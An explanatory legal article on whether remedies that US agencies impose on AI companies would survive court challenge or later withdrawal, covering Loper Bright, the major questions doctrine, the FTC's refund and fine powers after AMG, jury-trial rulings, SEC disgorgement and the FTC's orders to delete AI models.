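# The legal durability of AI remedies created by US agencies

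## Where agency power comes from and how courts check it

Congress creates federal agencies by statute and gives each a particular job. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive and anticompetitive business practices, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) oversees telephone service and broadcasting, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. An agency has only the powers that Congress grants it in its enabling statute. To act against a practice its commissioners think is harmful, the FTC needs one provision that forbids the practice and another that authorizes the commission to respond.

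Most of the statutes that agencies now apply to artificial intelligence (AI) never mention it. The FTC has nonetheless ordered companies to destroy AI models they built with unlawfully obtained data. The FCC has ruled that a 1991 law on automated phone calls covers AI-generated voices, and the Commerce Department has used an export order to take two models made by the AI company Anthropic off the market. These are all agency remedies, meaning measures an agency imposes to stop, undo or prevent a harm. A court may cancel a remedy because Congress never authorized it, or the agency may withdraw it, often because a new president has put new people in charge. A remedy is durable if it would probably avoid both outcomes.

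Much AI enforcement rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress wrote the first phrase in 1914 and added the second in 1938. In 1994 it defined an unfair practice as one that causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

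### The forms a remedy takes

Agencies have several kinds of remedy, which differ mostly in who has to go to court and when.

| Remedy | What it does | How a court comes to review it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Requires one named company to do something or stop doing it, after a proceeding inside the agency | The company asks a court to review the order, usually before a fixed deadline |
| Injunction | Has the same effect as an order, but a judge issues it | The agency has to prove its case to the judge at the outset |
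| Fine (civil penalty) | Takes money from the company for the government | The agency sues for the money, or the company contests a fine the agency has set |
| Refund | Returns money to the people who lost it | The agency usually has to ask a judge |
| Rule | Binds everyone in an industry or line of business | A company that the rule covers sues to have it cancelled |
| Licence requirement | Forbids an activity until the agency gives permission | The company sues, if Congress has left that route open |
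| Consent order | Binds a company to terms it accepted in a settlement | Normally no court does, because the company gives up its right to sue |

Congress grants agencies their powers separately, so an agency that has one does not automatically have another. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC's power to seek injunctions did not include a power to recover money.

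A company can challenge an agency's authority to issue an order by contesting the order in court. After an FTC order, for instance, it has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. If it misses that deadline, the order becomes final, and the company can no longer attack the order's validity when the government sues it for disobeying. A company that objects to a rule can usually sue without breaking it first. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies must act and how courts review their actions, governs most such suits. If the company wins, the court normally vacates, or cancels, the rule.

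Most companies the FTC accuses do neither of these things. They settle, usually without admitting liability, and the commission's regulations require every settling company to waive its right to challenge the order in court. Settling saves both sides the expense of litigation, but it produces no court ruling. An agency can therefore put the same remedy in consent orders for years, until it looks well established, without any judge having decided whether the statute allows it.

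### From Chevron to Loper Bright

When a case reaches a judge, the dispute is often about the meaning of a few words in the enabling statute. Agencies had a large advantage in such disputes for forty years, until the Supreme Court decided Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo in 2024.

Congress had allowed the National Marine Fisheries Service to require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for conservation. It had also required the industry to pay for the observers on three groups of vessels, but had not done so for Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the agency issued a rule that made herring boats pay whenever the government did not. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. Several family businesses sued, arguing that the statute did not authorize the agency to make them pay.

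The lower courts handled the suit under *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. *Chevron* deference had two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had addressed the precise question. If it had, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even when the judges would have read the words differently. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) counts more than 18,000 federal court opinions that cite the decision.

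The herring case shows how the second step helped agencies. Two of the three appeals judges in Washington found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" on who pays, so they deferred to the agency. The third judge thought the statute clearly barred the agency from making the herring fleet pay, because Congress had expressly made other fleets pay but had not mentioned herring. Under *Chevron*, the agency's reading only had to be reasonable, not better than his.

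The Supreme Court ended this arrangement on 28 June 2024, by six votes to three, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion on the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". *Chevron* had assumed that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it means the agency to settle the ambiguity. Roberts called that a fiction, because many ambiguities are unintended and interpreting unclear laws is judges' job. In his view, a statute has one best reading whether or not an agency is involved.

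A court that reviews an agency's action now proceeds roughly like this:

1. The judges read the statute with the ordinary tools of interpretation and settle on its best meaning. Ambiguity no longer hands the question to the agency.
2. Along the way they consider the agency's own reading, and give it as much weight as its reasoning earns.
3. They ask whether, on the best reading, Congress left the matter to the agency's discretion. If it did, they fix the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them.
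4. If Congress left no discretion, the action stands only if it fits the court's own reading.

Courts can still give weight to an agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), where the Court told judges to consider how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. A reading deserves particular respect if it dates from around the time Congress passed the law or rests on facts within the agency's expertise. An agency that applies an old statute to AI will find some of these conditions hard to meet. It cannot have had a view of generative models in 1914 or 1991, but it may be able to show that it has read the same words the same way for every earlier technology.

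The exception for discretion matters more in practice because Congress often delegates openly, for example by empowering an agency to define a term or to adopt measures that are "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) cites a 1944 case in which the Court accepted the National Labor Relations Board's finding that newsboys were "employees" with a right to bargain collectively, reasoning that Congress had assigned that determination mainly to the board. When Congress delegates this way, courts review the agency's choice under the lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which an agency generally meets if it considered the relevant evidence and explained itself. Much litigation has therefore shifted from whether the agency's reading is reasonable to whether a given word grants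 discretion. The Congressional Research Service thought that judges might find such grants more readily now that *Chevron* is gone, which would reduce the effect of that loss on agencies.

It is uncertain how much the end of *Chevron* deference has weakened agencies. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, so the change mainly affects the lower courts, which applied it until it was overruled. The Court also left in place earlier decisions that had upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron*. It did not decide whether the herring boats had to pay, because it had agreed to hear only the question of deference, and it sent both cases back for the lower courts to reconsider.

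The ruling can make a remedy either less or more durable. A creative reading of an old statute is now more likely to lose in court. But *Chevron* also let an agency reverse its reading with each new administration, and even override a court's earlier interpretation, as long as each new reading was permissible. If a court now holds that an agency's reading is the best one, that reading also binds the agency's next leaders. They could stop enforcing the law, but they could no longer reinterpret it.

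### The major questions doctrine

*Loper Bright* puts the agency and the company on roughly equal terms. The major questions doctrine is harder on agencies, but it applies only to a small class of very large actions. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to show clear authorization from Congress, and in its strictest version the agency starts at a disadvantage.

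The Supreme Court adopted the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but it had applied the same idea in 2000, when it refused to let the FDA regulate tobacco under general language about drugs and devices. The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, and the agency had used that provision for a plan to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court accepted that the phrase could literally cover such a plan, but struck the plan down because it doubted that Congress would have delegated so large a decision in such vague language. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student-loan rules did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion of debt.

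The latest and largest case concerned tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, in a declared emergency, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump used it to tax imports from nearly every country, and the government took in more than $200 billion. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act authorizes no tariffs. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented.

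The six justices agreed on how to read the text. The act lists nine things a president may do, including "regulate", and none of the other eight, such as "block" and "prohibit", raises revenue. The government could not point to any statute in which "regulate" includes a power to tax. In other statutes, when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds caps, time limits or required investigations.

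But only three of the six, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applies the major questions doctrine. Roberts pointed out there that no president had used the act for tariffs in its half century. He thought that the power claimed would transform the president's role in trade, and that the stakes were far greater than in any earlier case. He rejected the argument that emergency laws are exempt: "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Because only three of the nine justices joined this part, it does not bind lower courts as a holding, and the separate opinions are the best guide to how the doctrine will apply next time.

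Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the doctrine because the president's argument failed the ordinary test. Under that test, she reads a grant of power in context, with what she calls a "modicum of common sense" about how Congress usually delegates. In earlier cases, she had accused the Court of using its demand for clarity to defeat powers that Congress had granted.

Barrett accepts the doctrine but describes it as ordinary interpretation. The Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, so a sensible reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself and reads a vague phrase with that in mind. She does not require Congress to name the power expressly, since subtler clues can be enough. If the most natural reading of a statute favours the agency, she thinks the agency should win.

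Gorsuch sees the major questions doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role. He thinks courts should require specific language before accepting that an agency has an extraordinary power, even if a statute's broad words could plausibly grant it. If an old statute's general words naturally covered something enormous and new, Barrett could uphold the agency's action, but Gorsuch probably could not.

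The three dissenters also support the doctrine, but Kavanaugh, writing for all of them, argued that the statute passed the test. President Nixon had imposed a 10 percent tariff in 1971, and his lawyers had successfully defended it under the same words in an earlier act, so Congress, he reasoned, knew what it was granting when it repeated them in 1977. Kavanaugh also argued that the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs. The doctrine assumes that Congress does not hand over big decisions loosely, but in foreign affairs, he wrote, Congress does so deliberately to leave the president room to act. The Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute.

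Roberts answered the question only for tariffs. The president had conceded that the Constitution gives him no peacetime tariff power of his own, so any such power had to come from Congress. Gorsuch partly agreed with the dissent, accepting that the doctrine may have less force where the president and Congress both hold constitutional power over a subject, such as the armed forces. Neither opinion settles how the doctrine applies to orders that the government defends on national security grounds, so how it applies to an export restriction or a Pentagon blacklisting is less certain than how it applies to an FTC case about consumer fraud.

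### Signs that an agency has gone too far

Kavanaugh's dissent also lists four considerations that courts use to decide whether general words amount to clear authorization. Gorsuch describes them similarly, though the two justices assessed the tariffs very differently.

One sign is an old statute put to a new use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration tried to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans under a decades-old law aimed at workplace hazards, and the Court blocked the mandate. Courts are more suspicious if Congress has repeatedly considered giving the agency the power and declined. A related sign is the agency's own past conduct. The FDA, for example, maintained for years that it had no authority over tobacco before claiming some.

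Courts also consider whether an agency is acting outside its field. The justices did not believe that Congress had meant the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, to suspend evictions nationwide. Finally, courts distrust claims that a minor or cryptic clause grants a large power, because, as the Supreme Court has often said, Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes".

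No single sign decides a case. The Court let the government use a general power to set safety conditions for healthcare facilities to require vaccination for millions of healthcare workers, because such requirements were already familiar in healthcare and the health department was doing its usual work. On tariffs, Gorsuch agreed with Kavanaugh that trade is within the president's field, but thought the other three signs pointed against the president.

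Lawyers disagree about how much of the major questions doctrine survives. Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity counted the opinions in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. He found at least five justices, and probably six, for the view that the doctrine applies only when the claimed power is unprecedented, transforms the agency's role and has vast significance. By his count at least five, and perhaps eight, treat it as an aid to finding the best reading of a statute and reject Gorsuch's stricter rule. Sarinsky had co-written a brief in the case asking the justices for more clarity. His first total includes Kagan's group, who do not accept the doctrine. His count is a fair forecast of votes, but no majority opinion contains the three-part test.

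Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, reaches a similar conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*. He sees no issue on which Roberts would have ruled differently without the doctrine, describes Barrett's remaining support for it as nominal at best, and expects it to matter less from now on. He may be right about the presidency, but the vote count looks less favorable for a domestic agency such as the FTC or the FCC. The three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, objected to the doctrine only in foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh called himself a strong proponent of it. With Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, that makes six justices who still accept some version of it in domestic cases.

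### Five questions for each remedy

This body of law reduces to five questions that can be put to any AI remedy.

A court will now decide for itself what the statute's text allows. It will look for words that forbid the conduct and, separately, for words that permit the particular remedy. A statute can forbid the conduct without permitting the remedy, as with the FTC's refunds.

Whether the major questions doctrine applies depends partly on the size of the agency's action. The sums in the major questions cases ranged from billions of dollars in compliance costs to trillions in projected tariff revenue. An order against one start-up involves far less, so a challenger would have to win on ordinary statutory interpretation. A rule for a whole industry, or a licence requirement for the most capable AI models, comes closer to those sums.

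To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and give reasons. An order against a company usually follows a formal complaint and a chance for the company to be heard. Policy statements and letters take far less time, but an agency that skips a required step can lose in court for that reason alone, even if the statute allows the action.

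Someone must also be able to sue, and must do so in the right court. The two small businesses that brought *Learning Resources* persuaded a judge in Washington that the tariffs were illegal. The Supreme Court agreed but ordered their suit dismissed, because Congress had reserved such disputes for the Court of International Trade. Plaintiffs who had brought a parallel challenge there won. Congress has also barred most ordinary judicial review of some decisions, including those on export controls. And the people a remedy protects can seldom do much when an agency drops it, because since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

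How easily an agency can withdraw a remedy depends on the remedy's form. To repeal a rule, the agency must follow the same public procedure it used to make the rule and give reasons that a court can examine. It can reopen an order against a single company through a much simpler process, and it can cancel a letter by sending another. The Supreme Court has overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that protected FTC commissioners from dismissal over policy, so the people who make these choices now answer more directly to the White House.

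## Refunds and fines in the FTC's AI cases

Most of the FTC's AI cases are about advertising. A company tells customers that its AI product will do something it does not do, and the commission calls the claim deceptive under Section 5. Deception law is old and fairly settled, so few of these companies would gain much by arguing that Section 5 does not cover AI. Recovering money is harder, because the power to do so comes from other parts of the FTC Act and has been much narrower since 2021 than the commission once believed.

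### What the FTC has obtained

On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply, five actions against companies it accused of using AI hype to deceive people or selling AI tools that could be used for deception. In a companion blog post, the FTC (2024) links three of the cases (Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine) to its Business Opportunity Rule, which regulates the sale of money-making ventures. The other two cases concerned DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and Rytr, a writing tool, though the commission later cancelled its order in the Rytr case.

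Ascend charged customers tens of thousands of dollars to open storefronts on large retail websites and promised that its AI tools would earn them thousands of dollars a month. The FTC alleged that it took in at least $25 million. The commission sued for an injunction under Section 13(b) and refunds under Section 19, alleging breaches of the Business Opportunity Rule and a 2016 law against contracts that stop customers from posting reviews. The FTC's *Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2025) set the judgment at the full $25 million. The owners had to hand over bank accounts and the proceeds of property sales, and the order suspended the rest because they could not pay it. They neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they gave up the right to contest the order. The order took effect on 11 August 2025 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures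 Inc., et al* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California.

In March 2026, Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses, settled FTC allegations that it had made false promises about earnings and refunds, in breach of the Business Opportunity Rule and the Telemarketing Sales Rule. The judgment was for $18 million, of which the operators have to pay $50,000.

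Where the FTC alleged no breach of such a rule, its orders have involved much smaller sums, though still more than Air AI's operators actually have to pay. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and tell its subscribers about the settlement, according to the FTC. On 27 August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the broadcaster Cox Media Group and two marketing firms to pay a combined $930,000. They had sold an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to target advertisements based on conversations people's devices overheard. DiResta (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC found the service used no voice data and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. DiResta also describes an order restricting what Workado may claim about its detector of AI-written text, which was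 less accurate than advertised, but mentions no payment.

The sums in these orders must differ partly because some companies took more from their customers than others. But a Supreme Court decision about payday loans would produce a similar gap even between two companies that had taken the same amount.

### How the FTC lost its usual route to refunds

*AMG Capital Management v. FTC* concerned Scott Tucker's online lending companies. Their terms appeared to let a customer who borrowed $300 clear the debt with a single payment of $390. But under the fine print, the loan renewed automatically, and a customer who missed this could end up paying $975. Between 2008 and 2012, the companies made more than five million loans and collected over $1.3 billion in deceptive charges.

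The FTC took Tucker directly to federal court under Section 13(b), which lets it seek a "permanent injunction" in "proper cases". The judge granted the injunction and, relying on the same provision, ordered Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. The money was to go first to customers, and any remainder to the Treasury.

Congress enacted Section 13(b) in 1973, and the commission had used it to recover money since the late 1970s. At one point, eight federal appeals courts agreed that the section allowed this. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) noted that in fiscal year 2019 the commission filed 49 complaints in federal court and obtained $723.2 million in refunds and disgorgement. The commission filed only 21 new complaints in its own administrative proceedings that year.

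All nine justices nevertheless held that Section 13(b) does not allow the commission to recover money. Justice Stephen Breyer started with the text, noting that an injunction normally prevents future harm, whereas a refund repairs past harm. The provision applies to someone who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and most of it concerns temporary orders that stop a practice while the commission decides whether it is lawful. But Breyer did not think the text was conclusive, because the Court had allowed monetary awards under similar language in two other statutes, in 1946 and 1960.

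Breyer gave more weight to the rest of the FTC Act. Two years after Section 13(b), Congress added Section 19, which expressly provides for the "refund of money" but requires the commission to meet a deadline, complete an administrative case, and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. If the commission could already get the same money under Section 13(b) without meeting those conditions, it would have had no reason to use Section 19. Breyer thought Congress was highly unlikely to have written such a provision.

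The FTC replied that Congress had created two parallel paths and had approved the courts' reading by amending the FTC Act in 1994 and 2006 without changing the relevant words. The Court answered that isolated amendments on other subjects do not amount to approval. It left Congress to consider the argument that consumers would suffer.

Four decades of practice and the agreement of nearly all appeals courts did not save the FTC's refund remedy when a defendant challenged it in the Supreme Court in *AMG*. Newer remedies with much less practice and case law behind them, such as the FTC's orders to delete AI models, may be vulnerable too. The FTC lost *AMG* on an ordinary reading of the statute, not because courts had stopped deferring to agencies, since *Loper Bright* came three years later.

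### The routes that remain

The commission still has several ways to get money from a company. Each has its own conditions, set out in the FTC Act and in the FTC's (2025) account of its powers. The general federal five-year time limit applies to suits for fines.

| Route | Conditions | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds for breaking a rule (Section 19) | The company broke an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices, whatever it knew or intended | The FTC sues within three years of the violation | Refunds, damages or cancelled contracts |
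| Refunds after an administrative case (Section 19) | The FTC has a final order against the same company, and a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | The FTC opens its case within three years of the conduct and sues within one year after the order becomes final | Refunds, damages or cancelled contracts |
| Fine for breaking a rule | The company knew, or plainly should have known, that the rule forbade the practice | Five years | A civil penalty for each violation |
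| Fine for breaking an order | The company disobeyed a final order, including one it accepted in a settlement | Five years | A civil penalty for each violation, and further court orders |
| Fine after a penalty-offence notice | The FTC has already won a litigated administrative case about the same practice, even against someone else, and the company actually knew the practice was unlawful | Five years | A civil penalty for each violation |

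Section 19 of the FTC Act bars punitive damages, so the most the FTC can recover under it is what customers lost. Civil penalties are not limited to customer losses. The commission raises the maximum penalty with inflation, and it has exceeded $50,000 per violation since 2023.

Some other statutes give the commission the same powers by treating a violation of their terms as a violation of an FTC rule. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) lists the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act among them. A company would therefore face fines for a first offence if its AI tutor collected data from children under 13 without parental consent, but not if the company lied to adults about how well the tutor worked.

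Penalty-offence notices may offer a way around that difference in some AI cases. The commission sends a company a copy or summary of an earlier decision, which makes it hard for the company to claim later that it did not know the practice was illegal. Bland's *Undeterred by expected Supreme Court loss, advocates push Congress to strengthen FTC* describes a campaign in which the FTC warned more than 1,100 businesses, many of them direct sellers, about false earnings claims. An AI company that promised its customers easy income could receive such a notice. But the earlier decision must come from a litigated case, so a settlement does not qualify. The FTC's AI cases have mostly ended in settlements, so they do little to help the commission fine the next company that exaggerates what its AI can do.

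### A $10 million example

Suppose a company lies about how well its AI tool works and takes in $10 million by selling it to 2,000 customers for $5,000 each.

If a company's sales pitch broke no FTC rule, the commission can go to court at once under Section 13(b), but only for an order to stop. If the company has already stopped selling and has no plans to start again, the court may refuse the order. To recover money, the commission has to file an administrative complaint and win before an administrative law judge. The company can then appeal to the commissioners and, after them, to a federal court of appeals. The commission must wait until its order is final before it can file a second case, under Section 19, and ask a judge for up to $10 million.

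In that second case, the commission must also show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This should be easy with an invented income guarantee, but harder with an accuracy figure from a sloppy test or a model that performed well on academic essays and badly on everything else. A company that sincerely overrated its product might well keep the $10 million. It would owe no fine either way, because a first violation of Section 5 alone does not carry one.

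The Business Opportunity Rule would apply if the company sold the same tool as a ready-made business and promised to supply customers or online sales accounts. If the company made earnings claims that it could not support, the FTC could use Sections 13(b) and 19 in a single lawsuit, as it did against Ascend. It could seek an injunction and the full $10 million without first bringing an administrative case or proving dishonesty. It could also seek fines if it proved that the company knew or should have known about the rule. If the judge counted each sale as one violation, the theoretical maximum would exceed $100 million, though the FTC Act requires courts to consider a company's culpability and ability to pay.

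The three-year limit reduces what the commission can recover in both versions. If the company made its sales evenly over four years and the commission filed its first complaint on the last day, it probably could not recover the first year's $2.5 million. The delay is more harmful where there is no rule, because the company can spend the money while the administrative case goes on. Early in Ascend's case, the court froze the defendants' accounts and put a receiver in charge of the companies, but a judge who can order only an injunction has little reason to do the same.

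The Business Opportunity Rule applies to Ascend and Air AI because they promised people an income, not because of anything to do with AI, and it would apply equally to a company that sold vending-machine routes. Companies that sell AI products for ordinary use, as DoNotPay and Workado did, mostly fall outside the rule, even when their claims are false.

DoNotPay's $193,000 and the $930,000 in the Cox case came from agreements because, in a contested administrative case, the FTC can order a company only to stop. A company may still settle the matter by agreeing to pay. These payments are secure once made, but they do not show what the FTC could have won in court. A company with money for lawyers and some confidence in its product has good reason to offer less.

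### What juries have to decide

Fines raise a separate constitutional issue, the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial. That right covers the kinds of lawsuits that courts of law, as opposed to courts of equity, historically heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own proceedings because the defendant had a right to a jury. The Court reasoned that fines are a matter for courts of law because they punish people rather than restore what victims lost, and that the SEC's fraud charge closely resembled the traditional claim of fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could put more than 200 statutes in doubt.

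The Court limited the damage to agencies' power to fine on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers nearly $200 million for failing to protect customers' location data, and AT&T's share was about $57 million. The carriers paid and then argued that the commission had denied them a jury. The Court ruled against them eight to one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine is not binding when issued. A company can ignore it, without interest or extra penalty, until the Justice Department sues and proves the whole case afresh to a jury. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines by garnishing wages. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment and dissented only because he would have refunded the carriers, who had paid believing they had to.

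These rulings matter less for the FTC than the warning about 200 statutes might suggest, because the commission has never had the power that *Jarkesy* took from the SEC. Its own proceedings produce orders to stop a practice. To fine a company, it has to go to federal court, where the company can ask for a jury. The FCC can keep fining companies, including over AI-generated voices in phone calls, but a company that refuses to pay now knows that the fine won't be enforced until the Justice Department takes up the case. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may refuse to pay, though the cost of a lawsuit may deter some of them. If many refuse, the department could gain more influence over which fines the government collects.

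Section 19 of the FTC Act looks more exposed to challenge where it makes the commission's findings of fact conclusive in court when the commission seeks refunds after an administrative case. The FCC's fines survived partly because its findings carried no weight at the later trial. A company could argue that courts of law traditionally granted damages, so a jury must find the facts again before a court awards them under Section 19. The commission could answer that it wants only refunds, which are closer to what courts of equity used to order. If the company won, refunds after an administrative case, already the slower route, would take even longer. Refund cases over broken rules would be safer, since the commission can prove its facts in court from the start.

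### An agency with an express power to take profits

On the day it decided *AT&T*, the Supreme Court ruled for the SEC on disgorgement, the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct. The SEC had sought more than $4.1 million from Ongkaruck Sripetch over several penny-stock frauds. Sripetch argued that the agency first had to show that investors had lost money. Appeals courts had split on this question after *Liu v. SEC* (2020), in which the Supreme Court allowed disgorgement but limited it to a wrongdoer's net profits and said it should go to victims.

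The justices unanimously rejected Sripetch's argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on the traditional practice of courts of equity, which took away unjust profits without requiring that a victim had lost money (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*).

Five years earlier, the same Court had unanimously refused to let the FTC seek disgorgement, and the difference lies in the statutes. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) describes two SEC provisions, one allowing any equitable relief "appropriate or necessary" to help investors and the other naming disgorgement. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act mentions only an "injunction". The SEC was therefore arguing about the conditions for using an express power, while the FTC was arguing about whether it had the power at all.

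Victims of the same false claim about AI can have very different prospects depending on whether they bought the company's product or its shares. If the company in the example had told the same lies to investors and raised $10 million from them, the SEC could sue directly in court for its net profits. If the company had spent $3 million on legitimate business costs, the award would be about $7 million, and it would not depend on whether the company had also broken a specific rule.

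Even the SEC's power to obtain disgorgement is somewhat uncertain. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points to a concurring opinion in which Justice Thomas asked whether disgorgement now requires a jury. If courts held that it does, the SEC could still obtain disgorgement, but only after persuading a jury.

### Attempts to restore the FTC's power

Congress could reverse *AMG* with a short amendment. In July 2021 the House passed H.R. 2668, which would have added refunds, disgorgement and the cancellation of contracts to Section 13(b). The bill would also have let the commission sue over past violations, with a limit of ten years instead of the three in Section 19, and it would have applied to cases already in court. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

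Opponents objected mainly to the lack of conditions on refunds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted any new power to keep Section 19's test, which requires that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Several witnesses at a congressional hearing thought this would make it too hard to compensate consumers. The test could decide many AI cases, because it would separate sellers who made up a capability from sellers who mistakenly believed their product had one.

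No such bill had become law by July 2025, when the FTC last revised the account of its powers. In the Air AI settlement eight months later, the commission still relied on breaches of its rules. A restored power would have done little for Air AI's customers, who will share $50,000 because the operators could not pay more. It would matter most against a solvent company that used false claims to sell a popular AI product but broke no specific rule.

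## FTC orders to delete AI models

A fine or a refund lets a company keep what it built by breaking the law. If it trained a model on photos it had no right to use, it can pay, delete the photos and keep selling the model. Since 2019 the FTC has tried to prevent this with model deletion orders, which require a company to destroy both the data and the models it developed with that data.

No statute or regulation mentions model deletion as a remedy. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling on it and no company that had challenged the FTC's power to impose it. Wilf-Townsend thinks the remedy survives the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG*, but can be wildly out of proportion to the offence in its present form.

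### The orders from 2019 to 2024

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that collected the Facebook profiles of more than 50 million people through an app. The app promised not to take identifiable information, but it took each user's Facebook ID. The firm used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements. By the time the FTC charged it with deception in July 2019, the firm had already collapsed, and it did not oppose the case. The commission ruled against it that November and ordered it to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from the data even in part. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) notes that every other model deletion order it examined came out of a settlement.

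Everalbum, which was still in business, ran a photo-storage app called Ever. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The company turned the feature on by default and used some of the images to develop face recognition technology, which it also offered to business customers. Its website implied that it applied face recognition only with a user's permission, but most users outside Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could not turn the feature off until April 2019. According to the FTC, the company also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

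The FTC's consent order of May 2021 required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with the numerical face descriptions of users who had not given express consent. Everalbum also had to destroy any "Affected Work Product", which the order defines as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" that the company had collected from users of the Ever app.

The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum, so training on a single photo could be enough to require a model's deletion. The definition also covers all Ever users, so, read literally, it would have required Everalbum to delete even a model trained only on data from users who had agreed to face recognition. Later orders used similar language.

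| Company and year of order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy besides the data | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took identifiable Facebook data through an app that promised not to | Algorithms, equations and other work product that came even partly from the data | Section 5, in an unopposed administrative case |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models and algorithms developed even partly with Ever users' biometric data | Section 5, in an administrative consent order |
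| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper notice to parents or their consent | Models and algorithms developed even partly with the children's data | Children's privacy law, in a settlement filed in federal court |
| Ring, 2023 | Gave staff and contractors access to customers' home videos while advertising its cameras as secure | Models and algorithms developed from reviewing and labelling old videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible | Section 5, in a settlement filed in federal court |
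| Edmodo, 2023 | Used schoolchildren's data without telling parents or getting their consent | Models and algorithms developed even partly with that data | Children's privacy law, in a settlement filed in federal court |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without reasonable protection against false matches | Models and algorithms derived even partly from the customers' photos and videos | Section 5, in a settlement filed in federal court |
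| Avast, 2024 | Sold customers' browsing data after claiming that its products would block tracking | Models, algorithms and software based on that data | Section 5, in an administrative consent order |

None of the seven contested the remedy, and some had little reason to. Everalbum had shut down the Ever app in August 2020, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), and its business continued under the name Paravision. The settlement cost it no money, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty*. Losing some models may have seemed cheaper than years of litigation.

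The Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a court may approve a settlement with broader relief than it could have ordered after a trial. The judges who signed the four settlements in federal court, with Kurbo, Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid, therefore did not have to decide whether the FTC could have won the same terms if the companies had fought the cases.

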